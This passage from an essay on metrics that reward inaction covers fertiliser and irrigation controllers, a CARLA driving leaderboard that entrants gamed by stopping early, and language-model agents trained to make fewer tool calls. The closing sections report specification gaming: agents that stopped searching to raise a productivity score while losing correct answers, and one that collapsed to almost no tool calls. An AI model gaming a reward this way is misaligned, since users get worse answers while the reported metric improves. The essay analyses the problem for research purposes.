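- **Relative yield:** the grain gained over an unfertilised crop, minus 10 for each kilogram of fertiliser. This reward comes from earlier work with CropGym.
- **Yield and nitrogen loss:** 0.2 for each kilogram of grain, minus 1 for each kilogram of fertiliser and 5 for each kilogram of nitrogen leached.
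- **Financial:** the value of the grain minus the cost of the fertiliser, at Dutch prices from 2020.

These three agents had the same limits on timing and number of applications. They also had limits meant to keep efficiency between 0.5 and 0.9 and the surplus between 0 and 40 kg. The efficiency-trained agent did not have the efficiency and surplus limits because its reward already included both targets.

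The comparison also included two policies that weren't learned. Standard practice applies 220 kg in three fixed doses, following a field experiment on the same wheat. Demeter is an optimiser that is given the whole season's weather in advance, so its results show roughly what is achievable. The table gives medians over the weather of 1983 to 2021, in order of fertiliser use.

| Policy | Fertiliser (kg/ha) | Yield (t/ha) | Efficiency | Surplus (kg/ha) |
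|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 290 | 9.93 | 0.61 | 120.4 |
| Standard practice | 220 | 9.61 | 0.78 | 52.6 |
| Relative yield | 210 | 9.61 | 0.79 | 50.2 |
| Demeter | 202 | 9.73 | 0.83 | 39.9 |
| Efficiency-trained | 190 | 9.43 | 0.87 | 27.2 |
| Yield and nitrogen loss | 140 | 9.05 | 1.07 | −11.1 |

Efficiency rises with every reduction in fertiliser. The agent trained on yield and nitrogen loss would rank first if efficiency were the only measure, although it grew the least grain.

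That agent clearly under-fertilised. It grew about 6% less grain than standard practice, and in a typical season its harvest removed more nitrogen than went in. Its reward penalised leaching but didn't include the efficiency ratio, so it wasn't gaming that ratio. It lost less nitrogen to leaching and to the air than any other policy in the table (34.8 kg, against 45.0 kg for standard practice). Its limits on efficiency and surplus should have stopped it from depleting the soil, but the system was poor at predicting when those limits would be violated. The same weakness let the financial agent reach a surplus three times the permitted maximum.

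The fertiliser penalty alone doesn't explain why this agent applied so little. Under its reward, 5 kg of extra grain offsets the penalty for a kilogram of fertiliser. The relative-yield agent needed 10 kg of extra grain per kilogram and still applied 210 kg of fertiliser. One likely cause is the leaching penalty, since each kilogram leached cancels the reward for 25 kg of grain. Another is that the agent is penalised during the season but rewarded for grain only at harvest, which makes it harder to learn that fertilising is worthwhile. Baja and colleagues didn't test which cause mattered more.

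We can also infer little from this result about the research that inspired the reward, because the under-fertilising agent is new and was trained on a similar reward for a different crop and climate. *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2022) reported that its agents matched or exceeded the maize yields of earlier methods in simulations of Iowa and Florida while using less fertiliser.

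Compared with standard practice, the efficiency-trained agent used 30 kg less fertiliser and cut the surplus roughly in half, while yield fell by about 0.15 tonnes per hectare. But in 10 of the 39 years its efficiency was above 0.9, in the soil-mining range. Standard practice and the relative-yield agent stayed within the efficiency range every year.

The agent trained on efficiency missed the efficiency target more often because it was also aiming for a small surplus. Suppose a harvest will contain 180 kg of nitrogen. An efficiency of 0.9 or less requires at least 200 kg of input, and a surplus of 40 kg or less allows at most 220 kg. The agent has to land within this 20 kg range, only two steps on its dose scale, before it knows how the season will turn out. Standard practice usually applies more than 220 kg in such a case, so it avoids soil mining but misses the surplus target. The efficiency-trained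 agent's median reward was 0.99, so it missed at least one of the two targets in half or more of the test seasons.

In 2020, heavy rain on the day the wheat flowered reduced the crop's uptake of nitrogen. The agent had already applied 190 kg, and the harvest contained only about 140 kg.

### Other soils

Baja and colleagues trained the agent on one type of soil and tested it on others. Changing the starting nitrogen to 5 or 100 kg per hectare made little difference to yield or efficiency. On fine clay soil the agent reached a median yield of 9.88 tonnes and an efficiency of 0.88, though the results varied more.

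On coarse, sandy soil, the agent was more efficient than standard practice (0.74 against 0.69) and left a smaller surplus (55 kg against 78 kg). But its wheat yield was only 7.73 tonnes per hectare, against 8.54 for standard practice. A report of only the two secondary metrics would show an improvement and omit the loss of almost a tenth of the crop.

The agent's median application was 190 kg in all four soil tests, so it hardly adjusted the amount to the soil. Demeter ranged from 181 kg on coarse soil to 212 kg on fine soil. Demeter reached 8.57 tonnes on coarse soil with less fertiliser than the agent used, so the agent's low yield there came more from poor timing than from too little fertiliser. All these results come from simulation, and nobody has tested the agent on a real field.

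### Subtracting a charge for fertiliser

A training reward can encourage an agent to apply less fertiliser without using a ratio. Gautron, Padrón and colleagues (2022) built *gym-DSSAT*, a maize environment based on DSSAT, a crop simulator that agronomists have developed over three decades. The environment's default setting recreates a 1982 field experiment in Florida. The agent can apply up to 200 kg of nitrogen per hectare on any day. Each day's reward is the nitrogen the plants take up minus 0.5 times the fertiliser applied.

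An extra kilogram of nitrogen is therefore worth applying if it raises the crop's total nitrogen uptake by more than half a kilogram. This threshold is reasonable because Oenema and colleagues list 0.5 to 0.7 as the usual target for the share of applied nitrogen that cereals recover. Applying none is the best policy only if the crop would take up less than half of any dose, as might happen on soil already rich in nitrogen.

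Gautron and colleagues trained an agent with ordinary PPO on a million simulated seasons, which took about an hour and a half on a laptop. They then compared it over 1,000 new seasons with a policy that never fertilises and with the schedule the experts used in the original experiment.

| Average per season | Do nothing | Expert | PPO agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain yield (kg/ha) | 1,141 | 3,687 | 3,463 |
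| Fertiliser (kg/ha) | 0 | 115.8 | 82.8 |
| Number of applications | 0 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Nitrogen in the grain (%) | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Extra grain per kg of fertiliser | n.a. | 22.0 | 28.3 |
| Nitrate leached (kg/ha) | 15.9 | 18.0 | 18.3 |

The agent earned a higher average reward than either of the other policies, so it didn't learn to stop fertilising from this reward. The do-nothing column shows that unfertilised soil produces almost a third of the expert's yield, and that most of the leaching would have happened without fertiliser.

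The second-to-last measure is a different efficiency ratio, which divides the gain in grain yield over an unfertilised crop by the amount of fertiliser applied. A policy that applies no fertiliser has no score because both the gain and the fertiliser are zero. Small doses still have an advantage, as small inputs did in the earlier example.

The agent's ratio was 29% higher than the expert's, and Gautron and colleagues treat this as a sign of more sustainable fertilising. Some of the gain may come from applying less. The expert used 33 kg more fertiliser and grew 223 kg more grain, about 7 kg per extra kilogram of fertiliser. That is far below either policy's average, so the extra fertiliser lowered the expert's ratio even though it increased the harvest.

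A fairer comparison, which the paper doesn't include, would reduce the expert's three doses to a total of 83 kg and measure the yield again. If the agent still grew more grain, its advantage would come from better timing. This is plausible, because the agent applied much of its fertiliser around the time the maize begins to form flowers and needs a lot of nitrogen.

The difference in leaching is too small to show that either policy is better. The paper's text reports slightly less leaching for the agent than for the expert, but its published averages show slightly more, and leaching under each policy varies by about 12 kg from season to season.

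### Irrigation and the controller that never waters

Irrigation studies have a similar problem with water use, a simpler measure of economy than a ratio. A controller that never irrigates gets the best possible score on this measure. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mímir*, therefore do not count low water use as good control unless the overall cost is also low.

Mímir is a system in which a language model proposes each day's irrigation, a soil simulation predicts the effect, and fixed rules choose the final amount. The researchers tested it on recorded data from farms and research fields in Michigan, Texas and Colorado. Their main measure is a weighted sum of four quantities, where lower is better: the water applied, the shortage of water in the soil, the runoff, and the water that drains below the roots. Watering too little reduces the water applied but increases the shortage in the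 soil.

| Controller | Cost (lower is better) | Irrigation (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Mímir | 100.9 | 2.58 |
| Refill when half the available water is gone | 134.3 | 10.58 |
| Replace water lost to evaporation and plants | 440.7 | 12.70 |
| Farmers' recorded irrigation | 790.5 | 5.32 |
| DRLIC (reinforcement learning) | 924.5 | 0.35 |

DRLIC, an existing reinforcement-learning controller that Liu and colleagues reproduced for the comparison, used about a seventh as much water as Mímir but had the highest cost. Ranked on water use alone, it would have come first by a wide margin. Liu and colleagues don't explain why DRLIC irrigated so little, so the cause could be its training reward, the new fields, or how they reproduced it. The farmers' record shows that using more water than Mímir doesn't guarantee a low cost either, because timing also matters.

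Mímir became almost inactive when the researchers removed the simulation that predicts the effects of each proposal. Irrigation fell from 3.29 to 0.45 mm, while the cost rose from 149.5 to 730.5. Water stress builds up over days, so without these predictions, irrigating today appears to have little benefit.

Even with the simulation, a short forecast can make inaction look safe. In one example from the paper, the soil holds 19.7 mm of water and loses 3.8 mm a day, with no rain expected. The language model first proposes 8 mm of irrigation, but after two checks it chooses none, because the soil will still be above its lower limit the next day. If the weather stayed dry and the controller made the same choice each day, the soil would fall below the wilting point of 10.5 mm on the third day. The controller decides again each day and could start watering before then, but a 24-hour forecast gives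 it little warning.

The cost is a better measure than water use alone, but it depends on how heavily the researchers weight water shortage against water applied. The paper uses the same weights for every controller and location but doesn't publish their values, so readers can't check how much the ranking depends on them. It also describes a controller that never irrigates as a test for false savings, but doesn't report that controller's cost, which would show whether DRLIC's few waterings were better than none.

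## Simulated driving: a benchmark on which stopping early raised the score

The fertiliser agents could look efficient by applying less because their score divided output by input. A score without a ratio can also favour inaction, as one did in simulated driving. Much academic research on self-driving uses CARLA, an open-source simulator with virtual towns, traffic and pedestrians. Its developers run a public competition, the CARLA Leaderboard, in which driving programs steer a car along set routes and are ranked by a single score. Under version 2.0 of the rules, entrants could raise that score by stopping the car after a kilometre or two.

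### The driving score

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the *driving score* for a route as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by an infraction penalty. The penalty starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a number below 1: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.60 × 0.70, or 33.6. The final score is the average over all routes.

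Completion is the primary metric, and the penalty is a secondary metric for safety. Multiplying them rules out the do-nothing policy, because a car that never moves completes 0% and scores 0. Once the car is moving, however, it can still raise its score by stopping early.

The 20 official validation routes average 12.39 km, according to Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, and each contains around 100 scripted scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Suppose a driver handles nine out of every ten scenarios without a penalty and hits a vehicle in the tenth. If it completes the route, it has ten collisions, which reduce the penalty multiplier to 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, and its score to about 0.6 out of 100. If it parks after a fifth of the route, it has two collisions and scores 20 × 0.6², or 7.2.

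### Where to stop

Zimmerlin and colleagues worked out the best stopping point. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, x the fraction completed, and I the factor by which the penalty shrinks per kilometre. The expected score is then roughly

score = 100 × x × I^(xL)

Its slope is 100 × I^(xL) × (1 + xL ln I). Since I is below 1, ln I is negative, and the slope reaches zero when

xL = −1/ln I

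The left side is the distance driven, so the best stopping distance depends only on how often the driver commits infractions, not on the length of the route. Driving from 1 km to 2 km doubles completion, but going from 9 km to 10 km raises it by only 11%. Each kilometre lowers the penalty multiplier by the same percentage, so this loss eventually exceeds the gain from completing more of the route.

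A driver should finish the route only if −1/ln I is at least L. Stopping early therefore pays whenever I is below e^(−1/L).

For their own driver, Zimmerlin and colleagues used L = 10.295 km and estimated I at 0.43, far below the threshold of 0.907 for that length. The driver's best stopping distance is 1.18 km, or 11.5% of the route, for an expected score of 4.2. Driving the whole route would give 0.02. On a route of 12.39 km, the best distance is still 1.18 km, or 9.6% of the route.

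If a driver's only infractions are collisions with vehicles, stopping early raises the score when the driver expects more than about two collisions on a route. The penalty at the best stopping point is 1/e, or about 0.37, however good the driver is, but a better driver gets further before reaching that point.

The formula assumes that infractions are evenly spaced. If they occur at random, and all of them are collisions with vehicles, the best distance in this example increases to about 1.5 km, because some runs go longer without an infraction by chance.

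### Designers who programmed the stop

Zimmerlin and colleagues entered a version of TransFuser++, a neural network that predicts a path and a target speed from camera images and laser measurements. They trained it to imitate the recorded decisions of PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's own data. This training did not use the driving score, so the network could not learn that stopping early raised it. After training, they added a rule that set the target speed to zero once the car had travelled 1.5 km.

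They then measured the effect on the official validation routes, which are in a virtual town called Town13. The figures are averages over three evaluations.

| Driver | Programmed stop | Route completed (%) | Infraction penalty | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++, trained on all towns | No | 68.53 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| TransFuser++, trained on all towns | Yes | 11.47 | 0.43 | 5.10 |
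| TransFuser++, trained without Town13 | No | 50.20 | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| TransFuser++, trained without Town13 | Yes | 10.91 | 0.34 | 3.73 |
| PDM-Lite | No | 92.35 | 0.44 | 40.20 |

The stop multiplied the first driver's score by more than five while cutting the distance it covered by five-sixths. The network drove no better in the second row than in the first. (The scores differ from completion times penalty because the organisers multiply the two on each route before averaging.)

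Stopping early would not have raised PDM-Lite's score. Its results imply a factor of about 0.93 per kilometre, just above the 0.92 threshold for routes of this length. The scoring rule therefore worked as intended for a driver that was already good, but rewarded inaction in the learned drivers that the competition was meant to improve.

The winner of the 2024 competition, an imitation-trained driver that uses only cameras, also stopped early. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Once the driver has travelled a set distance, it stops as soon as the steering is nearly straight, to avoid stopping in the middle of a junction. The test routes are secret, so the team used a rough version of the expected-score calculation to find a plausible range of distances, then tried several on the official server. The driver scored 4.49 with a limit of 1,800 m, 6.87 with 2,100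 m and 6.35 with 2,400 m.

Choosing the limit this way is optimisation by hand, with leaderboard scores as the training signal, and the result was partly noise. Renz and colleagues submitted the 2,100 m version three times and got 6.9, 5.5 and 5.3, an average of 5.9. Three submissions at 2,400 m averaged 5.83, so the two limits performed almost the same. The 6.87 in the results was the best of the three 2,100 m runs, which all used an identical program.

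Every leading entry completed less than 19% of its routes on average. Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that all of them stopped early, "either explicitly or implicitly". An implicit stop can be unplanned, because a car that gets stuck after a crash also stops collecting infractions. Renz and colleagues list an older TransFuser++, not adapted to the new competition, that completed only 8.5% of its routes and scored 0.58. Low completion by itself is thus weak evidence of a deliberate stop. We know that the stops in TransFuser++ and SimLingo were programmed because their designers described them.

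Two of the competition's rules allowed the tactic. If a car takes no action for 180 seconds, the organisers end the route and move on to the next, but the car keeps its score so far. The organisers also penalise cars for driving much slower than the surrounding traffic, but they apply this penalty only when a car completes each quarter of the route, so a car that parks after 11% or 18% never reaches the first check.

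### Counting infractions per kilometre

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed replacing the infraction penalty with the per-kilometre factor I, which makes the score 100 × x × I. A driver with a steady rate of infractions has the same I at any distance, so its score rises linearly with the share of the route it completes. At I = 0.43, it would get 4.9 points for stopping at 1.18 km and 43 for finishing.

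Dividing infractions by distance removes the problem that the raw count created, whereas in the crop case dividing by fertiliser created the problem. Distance measures how much of the task the driver has done, so driving less improves the ratio only if infractions fall by a larger proportion than distance does.

If the driver stops before its first infraction, its infraction rate is zero, the multiplier I is 1, and the score equals the percentage of the route completed. Stopping then scores higher than finishing if the fraction completed is greater than the I the driver would have had over the full route.

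With I = 0.43, the driver would need to cover 43% of the route, or 4.4 km, without an infraction. If all its infractions are collisions with vehicles, a factor of 0.43 corresponds to 1.65 collisions per kilometre, since 0.6 to the power 1.65 is 0.43. At that rate, it would typically have seven collisions in 4.4 km, and the chance of having none is below one in a thousand, so the repair works well here.

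It holds up less well in the form that Zimmerlin and colleagues tested. To keep scores in the same range as before, they multiplied every coefficient by 0.2, so that a collision with a vehicle counts as 0.12 instead of 0.60. These harsher penalties lower I and make it more attractive to stop before committing an infraction. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) reports that TransFuser++ scored 4.94 under these penalties after completing 68.5% of its routes. A car that parked after 4.94% of a 12.39 km route, or about 600 m, with no infractions would get the same score. At 1.65 infractions per kilometre, the average distance to the first one is also about 600 m. A driver that could always stop just before its first infraction would therefore score about the same as one that drives fourteen times as far.

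This is a calculation, and no entrant has reported a driver that does this. Such a driver would have to predict its own mistakes, which is much harder than reading a distance counter. The harsher version did defeat the tactic entrants used, which was to stop at a preset distance. The published completion and per-kilometre factor imply a score of about 2 for that tactic, less than half of the 4.94.

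### Leaderboard 2.1

The CARLA team announced that version 2.1 of the benchmark would apply from March 2025, because entrants had worked out that ending the simulation partway scored better than attempting the full route. The team objected that people were now looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their driving agents.

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* keep the multiplication by completion but change the penalty to

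penalty = 1 / (1 + Σ c × n)

where n is the number of infractions of each type and c is a coefficient for that type. The announcement calls the new penalty linear. Only the sum in the denominator is linear, and the penalty itself falls steeply at first and then levels off.

| Infraction | 2.0: multiplier | 2.1: coefficient | 2.1: penalty after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
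| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

A first infraction lowers the score by about the same amount as before, but later ones lower it much less. Ten collisions with vehicles now reduce the penalty factor to 0.125, where the old rule reduced it to 0.006.

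The next table scores the driver with I = 0.43 on a 10.295 km route under all three rules, again assuming that every infraction is a collision with a vehicle. The driver's 1.65 collisions per kilometre, multiplied by the coefficient of 0.70, add 1.155 to the denominator for each kilometre driven. The middle column uses the original penalties, not the harsher ones.

| Distance (km) | Route completed (%) | Leaderboard 2.0 | Per-kilometre factor | Leaderboard 2.1 |
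|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 1.18 | 11.5 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 29.1 | 2.3 | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 48.6 | 0.7 | 20.9 | 7.2 |
| 10.295 | 100 | 0.02 | 43.0 | 7.8 |

Under version 2.1, the score of a driver with a steady rate of infractions rises until the end of the route, so stopping at a preset distance no longer raises the score. But the second half of the route adds only about 0.6 points, which is less than the typical variation between Renz and colleagues' identical submissions under the old rules.

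A driver can still gain by stopping if it bases the decision on its own infraction record. Suppose this driver covers the first 1.5 km without an infraction, which gives it 14.6 points. If it drives the remaining 8.8 km at its usual infraction rate, it will finish with about 9, so it should park. On routes where it has an early collision, it should drive to the end. If collisions occur at random, a clean start of 1.5 km would happen on about one route in twelve, so this strategy would add less than half a point to the average, far less than the fivefold gain under version 2.0. The announcement's statement that early stopping "will no longer be valid" is true only of stopping that doesn't depend on the driver's record.

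The old rule rewarded poor drivers too much for caution, but under the milder penalty, a driver that has already crashed many times loses little by crashing again. After ten collisions with vehicles, an eleventh lowers the score by 8%, compared with 40% under the old rule.

### Results since the change

No official contest has yet shown how competitors respond to the new rule on the main test routes. The official test server was inactive when Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) published *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, so they ran the Town13 validation routes themselves, using the 2.1 formula and no early stopping.

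Koran and colleagues took a released TransFuser++ and added a module that uses recent video to estimate the risk of a collision. They tried fine-tuning the existing driver with this signal and training a new one from scratch.

| Driver | Route completed (%) | Collisions per km | Infraction penalty | Score (2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 39.29 | 1.647 | 0.182 | 4.442 |
| Fine-tuned with risk signal | 41.89 | 1.609 | 0.217 | 5.069 |
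| Trained from scratch with risk signal | 46.41 | 1.583 | 0.199 | 4.881 |

TransFuser++ now scores 4.4 without a programmed stop, which it needed to reach a similar score under the old rule. It covers almost 40% of its routes. The cars failed to finish mainly because a crash often leaves a car blocked, which ends the route.

The driver trained from scratch went furthest and had the fewest collisions per kilometre, yet it scored lower than the fine-tuned one. Koran and colleagues attribute this to infractions other than collisions, but the total number of collisions probably contributed too. The driver trained from scratch had about 177 collisions over 111.5 km, while the fine-tuned one had about 168 over 104.3 km. Version 2.1 still counts infractions regardless of distance, and relies on higher route completion to offset the extra ones.

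Gerstenecker and colleagues adopted the per-kilometre score for the same long routes because the ordinary driving score can fall as a car completes more of a route. Their driver, PlanT 2.0, receives the true positions of surrounding objects instead of camera images. It completed 90.6% of its routes and scored 28.6, against 61.55 for PDM-Lite. When they left Town13 out of the training data, completion fell to 83.4% and the score fell to 13.4. The score fell by more than half while completion changed much less, so the per-kilometre score still measures safety as well as distance.

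Early stopping has ended in these evaluations because the researchers chose not to use it, which doesn't show that a rule can prevent it when people are trying to win. *MVAdapt* (2026), a study of drivers that adapt to different vehicles, still uses the old formula, which multiplies the penalties together and would bring back the incentive to stop early on long routes.

### Shorter routes and slower cars

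Another way to remove the incentive is to shorten the route. Bench2Drive, a benchmark that also runs in CARLA, has 220 routes of about 150 m with one dangerous scenario in each. It uses the multiplied penalties, but stopping early would raise the score only if the driver expected two collisions with vehicles within 150 m. On Bench2Drive, TransFuser++ scores 84.21 and SimLingo 85.07.

These scores are high partly because the test is easier. Koran and colleagues point out that routes this short are a poor test of long-distance driving, and that the drivers have already seen the test towns in training. A scenario that goes wrong also can't affect the next one, because the car starts afresh each time.

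Bench2Drive also reports a *success rate*, which counts a route only if the car completes it without an infraction. A car that parks early therefore gets no credit, however cleanly it has driven. This measure would be useless on the long routes. PDM-Lite succeeds on 92% of the short routes, and if it had the same chance in each of 100 consecutive scenarios, it would complete a long route without an infraction about three times in 10,000.

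A car can also do less by driving slowly. The first version of the CARLA Leaderboard had no penalty for low speed, and Renz and colleagues explain that most drivers went very slowly because it gave them more time to react. Gerstenecker and colleagues add that pedestrians became irrelevant at those speeds. Version 2.0 introduced the minimum-speed penalty in response. Bench2Drive leaves this penalty out of its driving score and separately reports the car's speed relative to nearby traffic, which it calls "efficiency". Unlike the efficiency ratios for fertiliser, this measure rises when the car does more.

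Bench2Drive's comfort measure has the opposite tendency. It checks whether acceleration, turning and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) stay within set limits, so a parked car would pass every check. Renz and colleagues retrained an older driving model called TCP on their own data, then adjusted its controls to suit the faster driving in those data. Its success rate rose from 18.6% to 37.8%, but its comfort score fell from 51.6 to 30.8. A ranking based on comfort alone would therefore have placed the original TCP above the retrained version.

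Two benchmarks based on recordings of real traffic show that it matters a lot whether progress is a requirement or only one item in an average. nuPlan compares the car's progress with that of the human driver in the recording. If the car covers less than 20% of the human's distance along the route, it scores zero for that scenario, however safe and comfortable the ride. Above that level, progress counts in a weighted average with safety margins, speed limits and comfort.

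The original version of NAVSIM, which scores a planned path for the next four seconds, has no such minimum. It multiplies the results of two checks, for collisions and for staying on the road, by a weighted average of progress (weight 5), time to collision (5) and comfort (2). A car that starts at rest and stays there can pass both checks and get full marks for everything except progress, for a score of 7/12, or 58 out of 100.

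## Language-model agents that stop calling tools

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to other software. When the model writes a search query or a few lines of code in an agreed format, the software runs the request and adds the result to the text the model is working from. Each request is a *tool call*, and an agent may make none or dozens before it answers. The primary metric is the share of questions the agent answers correctly. The number of calls is a natural secondary metric, and an agent can improve it by not looking things up.

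### Why developers want fewer calls

Tool calls take money and time. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *CARE-PO* that each call also makes later steps more expensive, because its result stays in the agent's working text and the model processes it again at every step. They measured this on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step assistant tasks, using a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Before any training to economize, the agent made 8.3 calls per question and processed about 104,000 tokens, or word fragments.

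Many of these calls are redundant. Ye and colleagues had another language model review every call in 221 GAIA attempts, and it judged that 68% of the calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. Typical examples were repeated searches, further checks of confirmed facts, and single lookups split into several. The judge reviewed the calls in hindsight, so no agent could avoid all the redundant ones in advance.

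Training an agent only for correct answers tends to increase its tool calls. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per question under such training. If calls are not penalized, the agent loses nothing by making one more.

Extra calls can even lower accuracy. Zeng and colleagues gave six leading models a code interpreter and tested them on school mathematics. Average accuracy fell from 93% to 86% on questions the models could usually solve unaided, but rose from 16% to 46% on harder ones. Regression to the mean probably exaggerates both changes, because the researchers sorted the questions by the same unaided attempts they used as the baseline. Still, the results suggest that an agent should drop some calls and keep others.

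Instructing agents to make fewer tool calls has not worked well. When Ye and colleagues stated a call budget in the prompt, the 9-billion-parameter model's GAIA accuracy fell from 40.2% to 35.4%, and it made slightly more calls than before. In *SlimSearcher* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a similar instruction reduced calls slightly, from 20.6 to 18.7, but accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Researchers have therefore tried training rewards that favor fewer calls.

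### Tool productivity

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, proposed a secondary metric called *tool productivity*:

tool productivity = correct answers ÷ tool calls

Both numbers are totals over the whole test, so the metric avoids the distortion from averaging one ratio per episode. But it has the same weakness as nitrogen use efficiency on rich soil. A language model answers some questions correctly from memory, so the ratio grows without limit as the number of tool calls approaches zero.

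Xie and colleagues trained a web-searching agent with a reward for making few tool calls and keeping its outputs short. The agent normally received this reward only if its answer was correct, but in one version they removed that condition. The last column below is calculated from their published accuracy and call counts.

| Benchmark | Answer must be correct | Accuracy (%) | Calls per question | Correct answers per 100 calls |
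|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Yes | 69.9 | 20.13 | 3.5 |
| GAIA | No | 13.6 | 0.07 | 194 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | Yes | 77.0 | 10.87 | 7.1 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | No | 44.0 | 1.42 | 31 |
| BrowseComp | Yes | 32.8 | 47.22 | 0.7 |
| BrowseComp | No | 0.7 | 0.20 | 3.5 |
| HLE | Yes | 27.8 | 19.51 | 1.4 |
| HLE | No | 12.4 | 1.17 | 10.6 |

Without the condition, accuracy fell on all four benchmarks while productivity rose at least fourfold. On GAIA, the agent lost four-fifths of its correct answers, and its productivity rose more than 50-fold. The agent learned this specification gaming in training. It had stopped searching but still wrote about 4,200 tokens per GAIA question.

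### The OTC-PO reward

Wang and colleagues wanted agents to reach correct answers with as few calls as possible. Their method, OTC-PO (optimal tool call-controlled policy optimisation), multiplies two scores:

reward = correctness × tool score

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer gets no reward however few calls the agent made. When Wang and colleagues added the two scores instead, they found that the model increased its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly, though they give no figures.

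They built two versions of the tool score. The first works with PPO, the algorithm used for the fertiliser agents. If an attempt makes m calls, and c is a constant that they set to the maximum number of calls,

tool score = cos(πm / (2m + c))

With a maximum of 4, the score is 1 for no calls, then 0.87, 0.71, 0.59 and 0.50 for one to four calls.

The second version compares m with n, the fewest calls that have led to a correct answer on the same question:

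tool score = sin(πm / (m + n))

If n is 2, a correct attempt scores 1 with two calls, 0.95 with three and 0.87 with four. If n is 0, the first formula applies. This version works with *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the method described earlier that compares several attempts at one task.

The next table shows selected results. The "before" figures are for agents trained on correctness alone, using other researchers' methods. Natural Questions is a set of factual questions that the agent answers with a search engine. AIME is an American mathematics competition, for which the agent can run code.

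| Model and version | Test | Accuracy before → after (%) | Calls before → after | Change in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, PPO | Natural Questions | 44.9 → 44.6 | 3.28 → 1.04 | +215% |
| 7 billion, GRPO | Natural Questions | 39.9 → 44.4 | 1.70 → 0.99 | +91% |
| 3 billion, PPO | Natural Questions | 40.3 → 35.5 | 1.74 → 1.01 | +51% |
| 3 billion, GRPO | Natural Questions | 40.4 → 44.4 | 1.43 → 1.01 | +56% |
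| 7 billion, GRPO | AIME 2024 | 36.7 → 36.7 | 2.1 → 0.7 | +199% |
| 1.5 billion, GRPO | AIME 2025 | 23.3 → 20.0 | 2.3 → 1.1 | +80% |

Wang and colleagues report up to 68.3% fewer calls and up to 215.4% higher productivity at comparable accuracy. Both figures come from the first row, where the saving is real. Over 1,000 questions, the older agent made about 2,240 more calls and got three more answers right. The same OTC-PO agent also beat the older one on all five of the other question sets, which were not used in training, with a third to a half as many calls.

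The third row also shows higher productivity, but for a different reason. Over 1,000 questions, the smaller agent made 728 fewer calls and gave 48 fewer correct answers, a loss of about one correct answer for every 15 calls saved. Whether that is a good trade depends on the resources a search uses and the harm a wrong answer does, and productivity measures neither.

Multiplying by correctness doesn't prevent this trade. Suppose an agent answers 66% of questions correctly from memory and 75% after one search. Under the first formula, its average reward is 0.66 without the search and 0.75 × 0.87, or 0.65, with it. Training would therefore favour dropping a search that produces nine more correct answers per hundred questions. The first search increases the average reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about 15% relative to answering from memory.

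Wang and colleagues argue, following an earlier proof, that a reward of this form doesn't reduce accuracy. The proof applies to an ideal policy that answers every question correctly, so the policy never has to give up accuracy to make fewer tool calls.

### Accuracy losses in other studies

*AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) criticizes OTC-PO for reducing accuracy by 14.2%. Fang and Sun did not rerun the method, because its code was not public. The figure comes from Wang and colleagues' own result in the last row above, where accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%. The exam has 30 questions, so the difference is one question, which is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests.

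Ye and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they reimplemented OTC-PO and trained three sizes of the same model with it. On GAIA, the method cut tool calls by 39% to 50% with accuracy at or slightly above the original model's. They then tested the agents on four sets of *multi-hop* questions, which require facts from more than one source, and the 4-billion-parameter model lost accuracy on all four.

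| Question set | Original 4-billion model (%) | After OTC-PO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| HotpotQA | 45.2 | 30.6 |
| MuSiQue | 21.4 | 15.6 |
| Bamboogle | 47.2 | 33.6 |

The 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 2Wiki fell from about 80% to 66.8%, while its tool calls fell from 6.8 to 2.1 per question. Its productivity rose from about 12 correct answers per 100 calls to 32. On Bamboogle, the agent averaged 0.42 calls per question and got 45.6% right, compared with 72.0% for an agent trained with Ye and colleagues' method. The 9-billion-parameter model lost less accuracy on 2Wiki, falling from 75.8% to 70.6%.

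This problem probably went unnoticed on GAIA because so many of the calls agents make there are wasted. The multi-hop questions need fewer steps, so an agent that has learned to cut its calls soon starts cutting necessary ones.

### The collapse at 27 billion parameters

The scores above for the 27-billion-parameter agent come from a copy that Ye and colleagues saved partway through training. After step 300 of 500, the agent's tool calls fell to 0.01 per attempt. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter agents did not collapse this way.

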